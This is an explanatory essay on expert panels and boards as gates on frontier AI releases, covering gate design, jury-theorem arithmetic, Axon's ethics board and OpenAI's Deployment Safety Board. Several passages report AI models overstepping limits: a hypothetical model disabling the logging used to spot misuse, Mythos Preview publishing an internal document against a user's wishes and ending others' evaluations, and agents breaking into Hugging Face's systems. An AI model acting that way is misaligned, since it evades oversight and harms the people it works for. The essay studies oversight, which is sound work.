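# Expert panels and boards as a gate on the release of frontier AI models

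## What a release gate is and how to tell whether it works

A release gate is a point at which a named body must review an artificial intelligence model before it can go to a wider group of users. The idea applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that are at or near the highest capability available at the time. By default, the company's management, which is also responsible for revenue, judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Advocates of a gate want the decision to go through a small deliberative body, such as a committee of directors or a panel of outside experts.

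### The kinds of release

A model usually reaches people in steps, starting with the developer's own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies and think some may never leave. They reason that a model that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour these firms have, helps its owner extend its lead over competitors, so the owner may prefer to keep it in-house.

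The next stage is limited access, for selected testers or customers. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. General access means anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. OpenAI scheduled that step for July, and Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* relayed a report that the US Department of Commerce had approved it after further testing. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides the same range into six levels and observes that each step toward openness helps outside researchers but makes risks harder to control.

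In a staged release, a developer gives access in steps and decides again before each one. An early and much-debated example was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text-generating model. Worried about fake news and automated abuse, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest nine months later, and used the interval for research with four outside institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse", though by then a group of students had built and published a similar model.

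Developers can take back only some of these steps. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a US export control order, according to TechCentral. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that once weights are published, the original developer will be unable to shut down the systems that other people build on them. A leak has the same effect. Stability AI began in 2022 with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. Even hosted access is only partly reversible, since an attacker who has found a software flaw with the model's help keeps that knowledge after the developer closes the account.

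### Where a gate can stand, and who can decide

A developer can put a gate before any of these steps, or earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", regardless of any plans to release it. Anthropic has announced that it will experiment with a two-week delay before it uses frontier models to train later ones, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A developer can also put a gate after launch. Partnership on AI advises developers to repeat the review when an update greatly expands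 what a model can do.

Whether a release gate covers internal use depends largely on the wording of the rule. A rule about "public release" does not cover internal use, but a rule about "deployment" may. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could plausibly cover more than public or commercial release. This matters because companies already use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

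The decision at a release gate can rest with company management, the public, or a small reviewing body. Management knows the model best and can act within hours, but it also bears the losses from delay. Members of the public can force a decision by complaining or cancelling as users, pressing for rules as voters, or protesting, though much of this pressure comes only after release. Members of a reviewing body read the evidence and debate it before reaching a verdict. Real arrangements combine these. At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Government officials, as in the GPT-5.6 case, are harder to classify because they resemble a reviewing body when they work from test results and a channel for public pressure when they do not.

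### Six features of a gate

Two bodies called "safety boards" can differ greatly, mainly in six ways: who appoints the members, what evidence the members see, what triggers a review, whether the verdict is binding, how much time the members have, and what the public learns afterwards. A hypothetical release shows how these features work together.

Suppose a company called Calder has given its new model, Heron, to two hundred selected testers and wants to offer it to every paying customer on 1 June. Calder's rules require a review whenever company tests show that a model can break into a practice network unaided, and Heron has done so. Calder's directors appointed two of the review panel's five members, and an independent foundation appointed the other three. The panel has fifteen working days to review an evidence file containing the test results, a description of the safeguards and management's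 judgement of the risk. Its verdict is binding, so Calder cannot open general access without its approval. Calder must publish the verdict and the reasons within a month, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker.

In the first week one reviewer notices that every test in the file lasted less than an hour, although customers will leave Heron running overnight. The panel asks for longer runs. In two of them Heron disables the logging that Calder relies on to spot misuse. The panel approves the release on condition that Calder moves the logs out of the model's reach, and Heron goes on sale on 22 June.

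Now change one feature at a time:

- With one day instead of fifteen, nobody could have run the longer tests.
- With a two-page summary instead of the full file, nobody would have noticed that they were missing.
- If the verdict had been advisory, meaning that the panel could only recommend, the chief executive could have kept to 1 June. That would have been an override, a decision against the reviewing body's recommendation.
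- If Calder's directors had appointed all five reviewers, the one who asked the awkward question might have thought about reappointment first.
- If only models above a certain size triggered a review, Heron might have had none.
- If Calder published nothing, outsiders would know that the date slipped and could only guess why.

Researchers and companies have proposed specific terms for several of these features. For appointment, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. For evidence, Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that developers should disclose about internally deployed models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Calder's file was weak on usage. The time allowed varies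 widely. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, while an internal check at Anthropic earlier that year lasted 24 hours.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the detailed publication terms for Apollo Research, an outside assessor that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

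### Two errors, and why refusals do not measure them

A decider at a gate can make two kinds of error. It can release a model it should have held (a harmful release) or hold a model it should have released (a needless hold). A needless hold also does harm. When OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, it objected that such a process keeps useful tools from developers, businesses and the security professionals who defend computer systems. How to weigh the two errors depends largely on the kind of release. A developer can cut short a harmful release on its own servers, and a decider can reverse a needless hold, but nobody can recall published weights. This is the best reason for a stricter standard for publishing weights.

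How often a gate refuses models is weak evidence of whether it works. Suppose two companies each build twenty models, four of which would do serious harm as first built. At the first company, engineers know the reviewers are strict, so they repair all four before submitting them. The reviewers approve all twenty, and nothing goes wrong. At the second, the reviewers approve whatever they receive, so engineers repair nothing. All twenty models are again approved, but four harmful ones are now in use. A high refusal rate is no more informative. Reviewers who refuse four of twenty models may have stopped the four dangerous ones, or they may have stopped four harmless ones and approved every dangerous one.

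The release of OpenAI's model Astra shows how much a count of refusals can miss. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and judged them sufficient. It restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. Two days later it released the model broadly, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This would count as one approval in a tally, even though the delay and added safeguards may be what a good gate produces. But they don't show that a reviewer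 caused them, because management had reasons enough of its own to slow down. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Management sometimes delays a model without anyone having refused its release, and a reviewing body's record of refusals would not include such a delay. On 30 November 2026, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's latest model and restricted employees' use of it until safeguards improved.

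A deeper problem is that nobody can observe the harm a held model would have done, because it never happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a rare case in which a gate's error did become known. Before the company let staff use an early version in tools that act on the company's computer systems, it restricted the model to a small testing group for 24 hours. Specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the recommendation before the company lifted the restriction. Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, the model posted an internal technical document on a public site against the user's wishes.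 In another, a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation and it ended everyone's similar evaluations too.

Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour. The worst actions were rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which automated tests imitate badly, and the short window had led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. The company still thought the check was worth having and plans to repeat it. It learned of these shortcomings only because it let the model through and watched its behaviour. If the testers had said no, the incidents would not have occurred, and nobody could have disproved a sceptic's claim that the hold was needless.

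It is also hard to tell whether GPT-2 needed to be held back. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls the model harmless in hindsight but says the concern was highly reasonable at the time. GPT-2 is one of the few cases where the developer later released the same model it had held, so it comes close to a test of the hold. But the full model came out nine months late, after people had had time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues also monitored mainly public forums, and they cautioned that skilled groups such as state-backed hackers are much harder to observe.

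### What would count as evidence

Changed decisions are the most accessible evidence of whether a release gate works. If a company records the date, intended users and safeguards it plans before a review, anyone can later compare the plan with what it released. The record has to begin early, ideally at the first worrying test result, or it will miss fixes engineers make because they expect the panel to refuse. A changed decision is not necessarily a better one. A panel that merely delays every launch by three weeks changes as many decisions as Calder's panel, which altered one safeguard for a reason that anybody can check.

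Later harm or withdrawal is evidence about the decision to release a model. An investigator has to check whether the evidence file showed any sign of the harm, since reviewers cannot weigh a danger that no test has revealed. The reason for a withdrawal matters too. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order, and according to Dawn the government lifted the curbs less than three weeks after imposing them. A list of withdrawals that left out the reasons would make this look like the recall of a harmful release.

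A panel's verdict is best compared with the decision of someone else who saw the same evidence. Management could record its own decision, based on the same evidence file, before it learns the reviewers' verdict. When the two agree, the review probably added little beyond the care that went into preparing the file. When they disagree, later events can sometimes show who was right. This method also separates the quality of the reviewers from the quality of their material. For example, a different panel with the same 24 hours of results on Mythos Preview might well have let it through too. When a model is held back, a trial with a small monitored group can partly show whether that was right, although vetted partners are the users least likely to misuse it.

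Even this comparison would have few cases to draw on. If reviewers and management disagreed on five releases and the reviewers were right every time, picking a side by coin toss would match that record about once in 32 tries. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and the two sides would presumably agree on most of them, so five disagreements could take many years to collect.

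## Arguments for and against giving the decision to a small body

There have been few major releases to learn from, so people who argue about release gates rely on general reasons for trusting or distrusting small groups. Most of these reasons come from political theory written with parliaments, senates and juries in mind, and only some of them apply to a panel that reviews AI models.

### Filtering public pressure

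A company that reviews its own product has a conflict of interest. In *Federalist 10*, an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison (1787) wrote that a man may not judge his own case because his interest "would certainly bias his judgment". He thought a group of people even less fit to be both judge and party. By that reasoning, a board committee whose members hold a lot of the company's stock is not much of an improvement on management.

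In *Federalist 10*, Madison argued for handing government to a small number of citizens elected by the rest. He thought that passing public opinion through such a body would "refine and enlarge the public views", because its members could best discern the country's true interest. But he admitted that it could have the opposite effect, since schemers can win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. He also wanted enough representatives to guard against conspiracy by a few, but not so many that the body became disorderly. A panel of five people from one professional circle may be too small by his standard. His representatives also had to win elections, which members of a release panel do not. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect calmer judgement from a panel, but it doesn't show that its members would want what the public wants.

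He discussed public passion more directly in *Federalist 63*, an essay on the Senate that historians usually credit to him, though its authorship was once disputed. He wrote that the people, carried away by passion or misled by interested men, sometimes call for measures that they will later be the first to regret. A "temperate and respectable body of citizens" can then delay those measures until reason returns. His example was Athens, which condemned citizens to death and afterwards put up statues to them. In the case of AI, customers may clamour for a model, as they did for GPT-4o in 2025, or one frightening news story may lead people to demand the withdrawal of a useful one.

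But Madison was defending a power to delay. In the same passage he held that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought ultimately to prevail over its rulers. His reasoning fits well with a panel that can delay a model's release for sixty days, but a permanent veto with no appeal needs a different argument.

Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (November 1774) gives a fuller account of what a decision-maker owes the public. Burke, newly elected to Parliament, rejected his fellow member's view that voters' instructions should bind a member. He said a member owes his constituents hard work, close communication and serious attention to their wishes, but also his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He objected that instructions settle a question before anyone has debated it and give the decision to people who may be "three hundred miles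 distant from those who hear the arguments". Customers demanding a new model are in a similar position, since they have not read the evidence file.

Burke also objected to an arrangement in which "one set of men deliberate, and another decide". He was referring to voters dictating to Parliament, but the objection also applies to an advisory panel, whose members may spend weeks on the evidence before an executive who may have read only a summary makes the decision. Anyone who cites Burke in favour of expert review should therefore want the review to be binding.

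The reply to Burke is that his constituents could vote him out, whereas members of a release panel face no election. His independence caused so much discontent in Bristol that by 1780 he could not win there, so he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Someone who does not depend on the public usually depends on somebody else, as Burke then did on Rockingham, and a reviewer depends on whoever controls reappointment.

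### Accuracy and the jury theorem

Another reason for using a panel is that several people may be right more often than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785 for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each member of a group has the same probability of picking the correct option, that probability is above one half, and members make their mistakes independently, then the probability that a majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, because more tosses make it more likely that most of them come out correct.

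For a panel of nine, a correct majority means at least five correct votes. Its probability is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than picking one member at random. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the members already have.

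Independence is the assumption that most obviously fails for a release panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, training and working conditions. Reviewers on a company's panel all read the same evidence file, which the company wrote.

Suppose that the file is sound in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth it misleads everybody, and each member is then right only 30% of the time. With a sound file the panel of nine is right 90.1% of the time, and with a misleading one 9.9%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90.1% + 0.1 × 9.9%, or about 82%. The same sum for other sizes of panel gives:

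| Members | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Right 70% of the time, but the file misleads everyone in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 73% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 89% |

When one file in ten is misleading, no panel of any size can be right more than 90% of the time, because a very large panel is almost always wrong about the misleading files. Improving the evidence does more than adding members can. Cutting the misleading files to one in twenty raises the nine-member panel's accuracy to about 86%. With the old files, the company would need six more reviewers to match that.

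An honest company can still produce a misleading file, as Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview showed. A panel gets closer to Condorcet's conditions if some of its evidence comes from sources other than that file, such as tests that an outside group designs and runs, raw records instead of summaries, or private conversations with the engineers. Choosing independent-minded reviewers does not remove the need for this other evidence.

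Supporters of small panels cannot easily rely on the theorem, because it also favours large groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe such results as the technical core of the case for large democratic bodies over small undemocratic ones. About 165 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time would match nine experts who are each right 70% of the time, and a whole electorate would do much better. Supporters of a small panel therefore have to argue that the public would do worse than a coin toss on this question, or that its errors are highly correlated. Both are plausible when most people know a model only through its marketing and a few news stories. The developer cannot fix this by publishing the whole file, because parts of it might help an attacker.

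### What happens when the members talk

In Condorcet's model, members vote but do not have to talk to each other. Reviewers do talk, which can help if one member notices what the others missed, but can also hurt. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people in a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussion. He gave two main explanations. First, most of the arguments raised favour the side the group already leans towards, so each member hears new reasons for it and few against it. Second, members want the others to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they see where the group stands.

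Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups. They did the same with residents of Colorado Springs, a conservative city. After discussion, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more uniform, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards.

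A release panel could polarize in either direction. Former AI developers who start out thinking that a model is probably fine may become certain of it as they talk, and safety researchers who start out worried may become more worried. Polarization depends on the members' initial lean, so whoever appoints them has some control over it. A chair can also collect written verdicts before the discussion starts, which preserves some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. James Fishkin, a political scientist, runs "deliberative polls" in which random samples of citizens discuss an issue with the help of moderators and balanced briefing papers. He reports that his groups do not drift consistently to extremes. Researchers have measured a related kind of herding in US drug advisory committees, which vote on real products.

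In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that on hard problems, differences in how a group's members think can matter more than their individual ability. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers take turns improving a solution. The best individuals in the model tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck on the same solution. A random group from the same pool includes someone who searches differently and can improve the solution when the others are stuck. Landemore concludes that if a decision-making body must be small, there is a good case for choosing its members by lottery.

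Her argument is weaker for a release panel than for a legislature. Hong and Page assumed that every problem-solver has some competence and that everyone recognizes a better solution on seeing it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem is close to trivial once one spells out its assumptions. Most randomly chosen people have nothing to contribute on whether a model can help someone synthesize a pathogen. Still, a modest version of the practical advice holds. A fifth machine-learning researcher probably adds less to a panel than its first hospital administrator or fraud investigator, who knows how people misuse things outside a laboratory.

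### Three complaints that need different repairs

Even an accurate panel may have no right to decide. Critics tend to treat three separate objections as one. The panel's members may not resemble the people the decision affects. People outside the panel may be unable to question, remove or overrule the members. The decision may also depend on values, where expertise gives no special authority.

A small body may be unrepresentative of the public, unaccountable to it, or without expertise in the value judgments it makes, and fixing one of these problems often leaves the others. Citizens chosen by lot resemble the public but answer to no one once their service ends. Voters can hold an elected minister to account, though the minister may resemble very few of them. Even a virologist elected by the whole country would have no professional knowledge of how much epidemic risk is worth accepting in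 exchange for faster medical research.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that any proposed list of experts will meet reasonable objections. For example, educated people may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, and people outside the group cannot rule this out.

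Estlund was writing about laws that coerce citizens. A company that declines to sell a model coerces nobody, so it hardly needs a public mandate to hold one back. Releasing a model without a mandate is harder to justify, because release can expose people to risks they never agreed to. But management has no mandate to impose those risks either, so the objection doesn't support leaving the decision with management. It better supports giving the decision to a panel that a legislature creates and can abolish.

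In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to what she calls blind deference, in which citizens must accept decisions they can neither check nor influence. Lafont could answer that public trust in bridge engineers and airline pilots is not blind, because crashes are public and governments can change the rules. A release panel has no comparable record, and most of its evidence is confidential. Lafont makes the same objection to citizens' assemblies, because after weeks of briefings the participants no longer think like the people they supposedly represent, and everyone else must take their conclusions on trust.

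The objection about values is the hardest to address, and it applies even to choices that look purely technical, such as how many votes a release requires. If nine reviewers each judge correctly 70% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, then under simple majority rule they approve about 10% of dangerous models and hold about 10% of safe ones. If release requires seven votes, they approve only about 0.4% of dangerous models but hold 54% of safe ones. Test results can't settle which rule is better, because that depends on how much worse a harmful release is than a needless hold, and technical experts' answers to that question count for no more than anyone else's.

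### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser electroshock weapon and most American police body cameras, provided an unusually well-documented test of these arguments in 2022. Its AI Ethics Board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board was advisory but influenced the company for several years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board's results included Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

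In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), which nine former board members wrote with staff of the Policing Project at New York University's law school, describes the year of work that followed. The board narrowed the question to a pilot programme in which police could use the drone only in place of a gun, when an armed person put officers in danger. It drew up safeguards before it voted. The drone could never fire on its own, a supervisor would have to unlock each shot, and the public would get a record of every use. Assuming that Axon would adopt all of these safeguards, the board voted eight to four against the pilot.

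The majority's main doubts were about the police. These members argued that departments often fail to enforce their own rules, that the country's 18,000 or so agencies vary enormously in quality, and that officers who lose their job at one frequently find work at another. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought a few cities should try the drone with the proposed safeguards.

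That vote took place in May 2022, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, put the vote a week before the company's decision. The former board members, who were there, put it less than three weeks before the announcement. They had never evaluated the drone for use in schools. Axon told them of the plan shortly before announcing it, and they pleaded with the company to wait.

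Nine of the twelve resigned. One of them told Reuters so before Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on Sunday 5 June that the company was pausing the project, according to the Reuters report that UAS Vision reposted. The nine published their statement the next day. (Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, dates the pause to that Monday.)

Madison expected a small body to slow down a hasty public, but at Axon the chief executive was the hasty one. Smith told Balsamo that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, and he defended the announcement as the start of a public conversation. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, replied that Axon could not have had a product for a couple of years anyway, and that Smith was "jumping over the head of the board". An executive who wants to get around a panel can appeal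 to the public, and that appeal may be sincere.

A binding vote would have stopped the police pilot, but the board had not voted on drones in schools. Stopping the announcement of that use would also have required a rule forbidding any new use until the board had reviewed it. Axon had promised to consult the board before such announcements, and the members say that it broke the promise.

What did produce the pause was nine well-known people leaving in public, which a board can do only once. By September 2023, as The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found, the old board's reports had gone from Axon's website. An Axon executive vice president led the new advisory council, which had published no reports there. Axon had bought a maker of military drones and was still exploring the idea of arming drones with Tasers, though it had not sold any. The idea of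 armed drones in schools also outlived the board. In October 2026 a high school in Deltona, Florida, became the first to try drones that remote pilots can send against an attacker, with pepper gel in place of Tasers, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

The board's majority may still have been wrong. Axon estimated that police could probably have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share its analysis when The Markup asked, so the figure deserves little weight. But if the true share is even a small fraction of that, a needless hold would have led to many deaths, and the four members who voted for a pilot had a serious case.

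### Splitting the question between citizens and experts

The Axon members did not think their own approval should be enough. Friedman and colleagues report that all but one wanted a legislature to authorize the drones before any police department in the pilot used them. For some of the four who supported the pilot, this requirement was an important reason for their support. In effect, the members offered to judge the safeguards and let elected representatives decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

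At a minimum, a release panel could have a duty to publish its reasons. Outsiders could then check the reasoning, and over some years they would have a record to help them judge whether to defer to the panel. The panel's right to publish has to be agreed in advance. Members of Axon's board had signed non-disclosure agreements, and their report could discuss the drone only because the company had already made its plans public.

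A panel can also include lay members, who can ask who bears the risk and object when a specialist treats "the risk is small" as if it meant "the risk is acceptable". One lay member among eight specialists will probably defer to them, but three with their own adviser are less likely to. Lay members do less to make the panel accountable, since they too need someone who can remove them.

Under the most ambitious proposal, a panel of citizens drawn by lot sets the acceptable risk, and experts judge whether a particular model meets it. This answers the complaint about values, and it works reasonably well for harms that are frequent enough to measure. For instance, citizens could decide that a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000, and testers could then check a large sample of conversations from a limited release. AI companies have run public consultations,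 but asking people what they prefer gives them much less power than letting them set a limit that binds the company.

This division is harder to maintain for rare disasters, which are the main reason to have a gate. Suppose a citizens' panel allows Calder, the invented company from the first section, to release its model Heron only if the chance that Heron enables a lethal attack within a year is below 10 in 10,000. Five experts read the file and estimate the chance at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 100 in 10,000. Heron passes if the middle estimate of 5 is used, but fails if the average of about 23 is used. The average gives more weight to the one alarmed expert, so choosing between the two is partly a decision about how cautious to be, which was supposed to be the citizens' job. The citizens could choose the average beforehand, but then a single reviewer could block any model by giving a high enough estimate.

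People also make value judgements before they estimate anything. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such judgements, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. When someone at Calder made the seemingly technical decision that hour-long tests would do, they were also deciding how much undetected risk to leave for customers.

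The citizens, in turn, depend on experts for nearly everything they know about the risk. Whoever writes the briefing can change the limit they set by describing the same danger as "one in a thousand" or as "less likely than a serious car accident". Because the citizens set the limit in advance, they also lack information they would want, such as a particular model's benefits and whether a competitor is about to release a similar one. The experts may also face a use that the citizens never considered, as Axon's board did with schools.

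A workable version would have to let the panel send some questions back to the citizens. The experts would publish their separate estimates instead of a single yes or no. When most estimates fell clearly on one side of the limit, the panel would apply it. When the estimates straddled the limit, or the model raised a danger that the limit did not cover, the citizens would reconvene to consider the disagreement. That could take weeks, and it would take longest in the hardest cases, when the company is also likely to have the most at stake in launching on time.

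## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and the 2023 board crisis

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, set up the Deployment Safety Board as a gate on the release of their most capable models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In 2022 Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 that the safety board had not reviewed. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, partly because they doubted what he told them about safety reviews, but he returned within five days.

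Much of the public evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit tried in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The witnesses testified under oath, so their accounts deserve more weight than anonymous remarks to reporters. But the lawyers on each side chose their questions to win a case about money and charity law, so the testimony may leave out parts of the safety board's history.

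### How the safety board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and included results from adversarial tests and sometimes from outside evaluators. The safety board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, where it could add safeguards the model itself lacked.

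As described, the safety board had a clear trigger for review and a proper file of evidence to consider. But Microsoft did not name the members, say how many each company appointed, or explain how disagreements were settled, and the membership does not appear to be public. Both companies stood to earn money from the models, so by Madison's standard the board was a judge in its own case. The best argument for a joint body is that two companies with different interests might catch each other's mistakes.

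Insiders were not very impressed by the safety board. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that making models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear way to test them for safety, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto (2026). She described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024, in a story the NZ Herald also ran, that safety procedures like the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. That alone proves little, since even a strict board might approve everything it receives. It is more revealing that one of the two companies released a model without asking the board.

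### The test in India

The facts about Microsoft's chatbot tests in India took years to come out. Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot code-named Sydney in November 2022, and it was already misbehaving, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. When the chatbot's general release went badly in February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020.

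Kokotajlo gave the New York Times a different account. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing tested in India in 2022 contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's policy paper, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and said that Microsoft had used them for GPT-4. The denial weakened Kokotajlo's complaint at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint and that Microsoft disputed it.

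Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. In May, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The bypass is therefore well established, but it remains unclear how many users got the new model rather than an older one.

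If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody at the company knew of the plan in advance. But Kokotajlo said that the safety board found out afterwards, from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Altman did not tell the directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. One director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee, according to Madhyamam Online.

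Campbell objected even though she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. Models would become more powerful, and she thought OpenAI needed to get into the habit of following its safety procedures before a failure could do serious damage. Her argument is persuasive because nobody can know that a model is harmless before it is reviewed. If staff can skip the review whenever a model seems safe, they are relying on the same quick judgement that the review was supposed to check.

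The India test also produced warnings that nobody used. According to Semafor, a Microsoft executive claimed in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. A reviewer who asked for the complaints from India could have seen them before the launch. Even if they concerned an older model, they showed how the product could go wrong.

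Microsoft could bypass the safety board because it had everything it needed to release the model. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft owned Bing. The companies had promised to get the board's approval, but no technical barrier enforced that promise. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft put the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing despite OpenAI's warnings about the risks.

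OpenAI could withhold a model from its partner until the reviewers approve it, or rely on a contract with a penalty for breach. Altman testified in 2026 that Microsoft can commercialize only what OpenAI itself commercializes, so if OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Such a term would give OpenAI a right to object, but someone would still have to notice a breach and be willing to confront the company that supplies OpenAI's computers.

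### GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo

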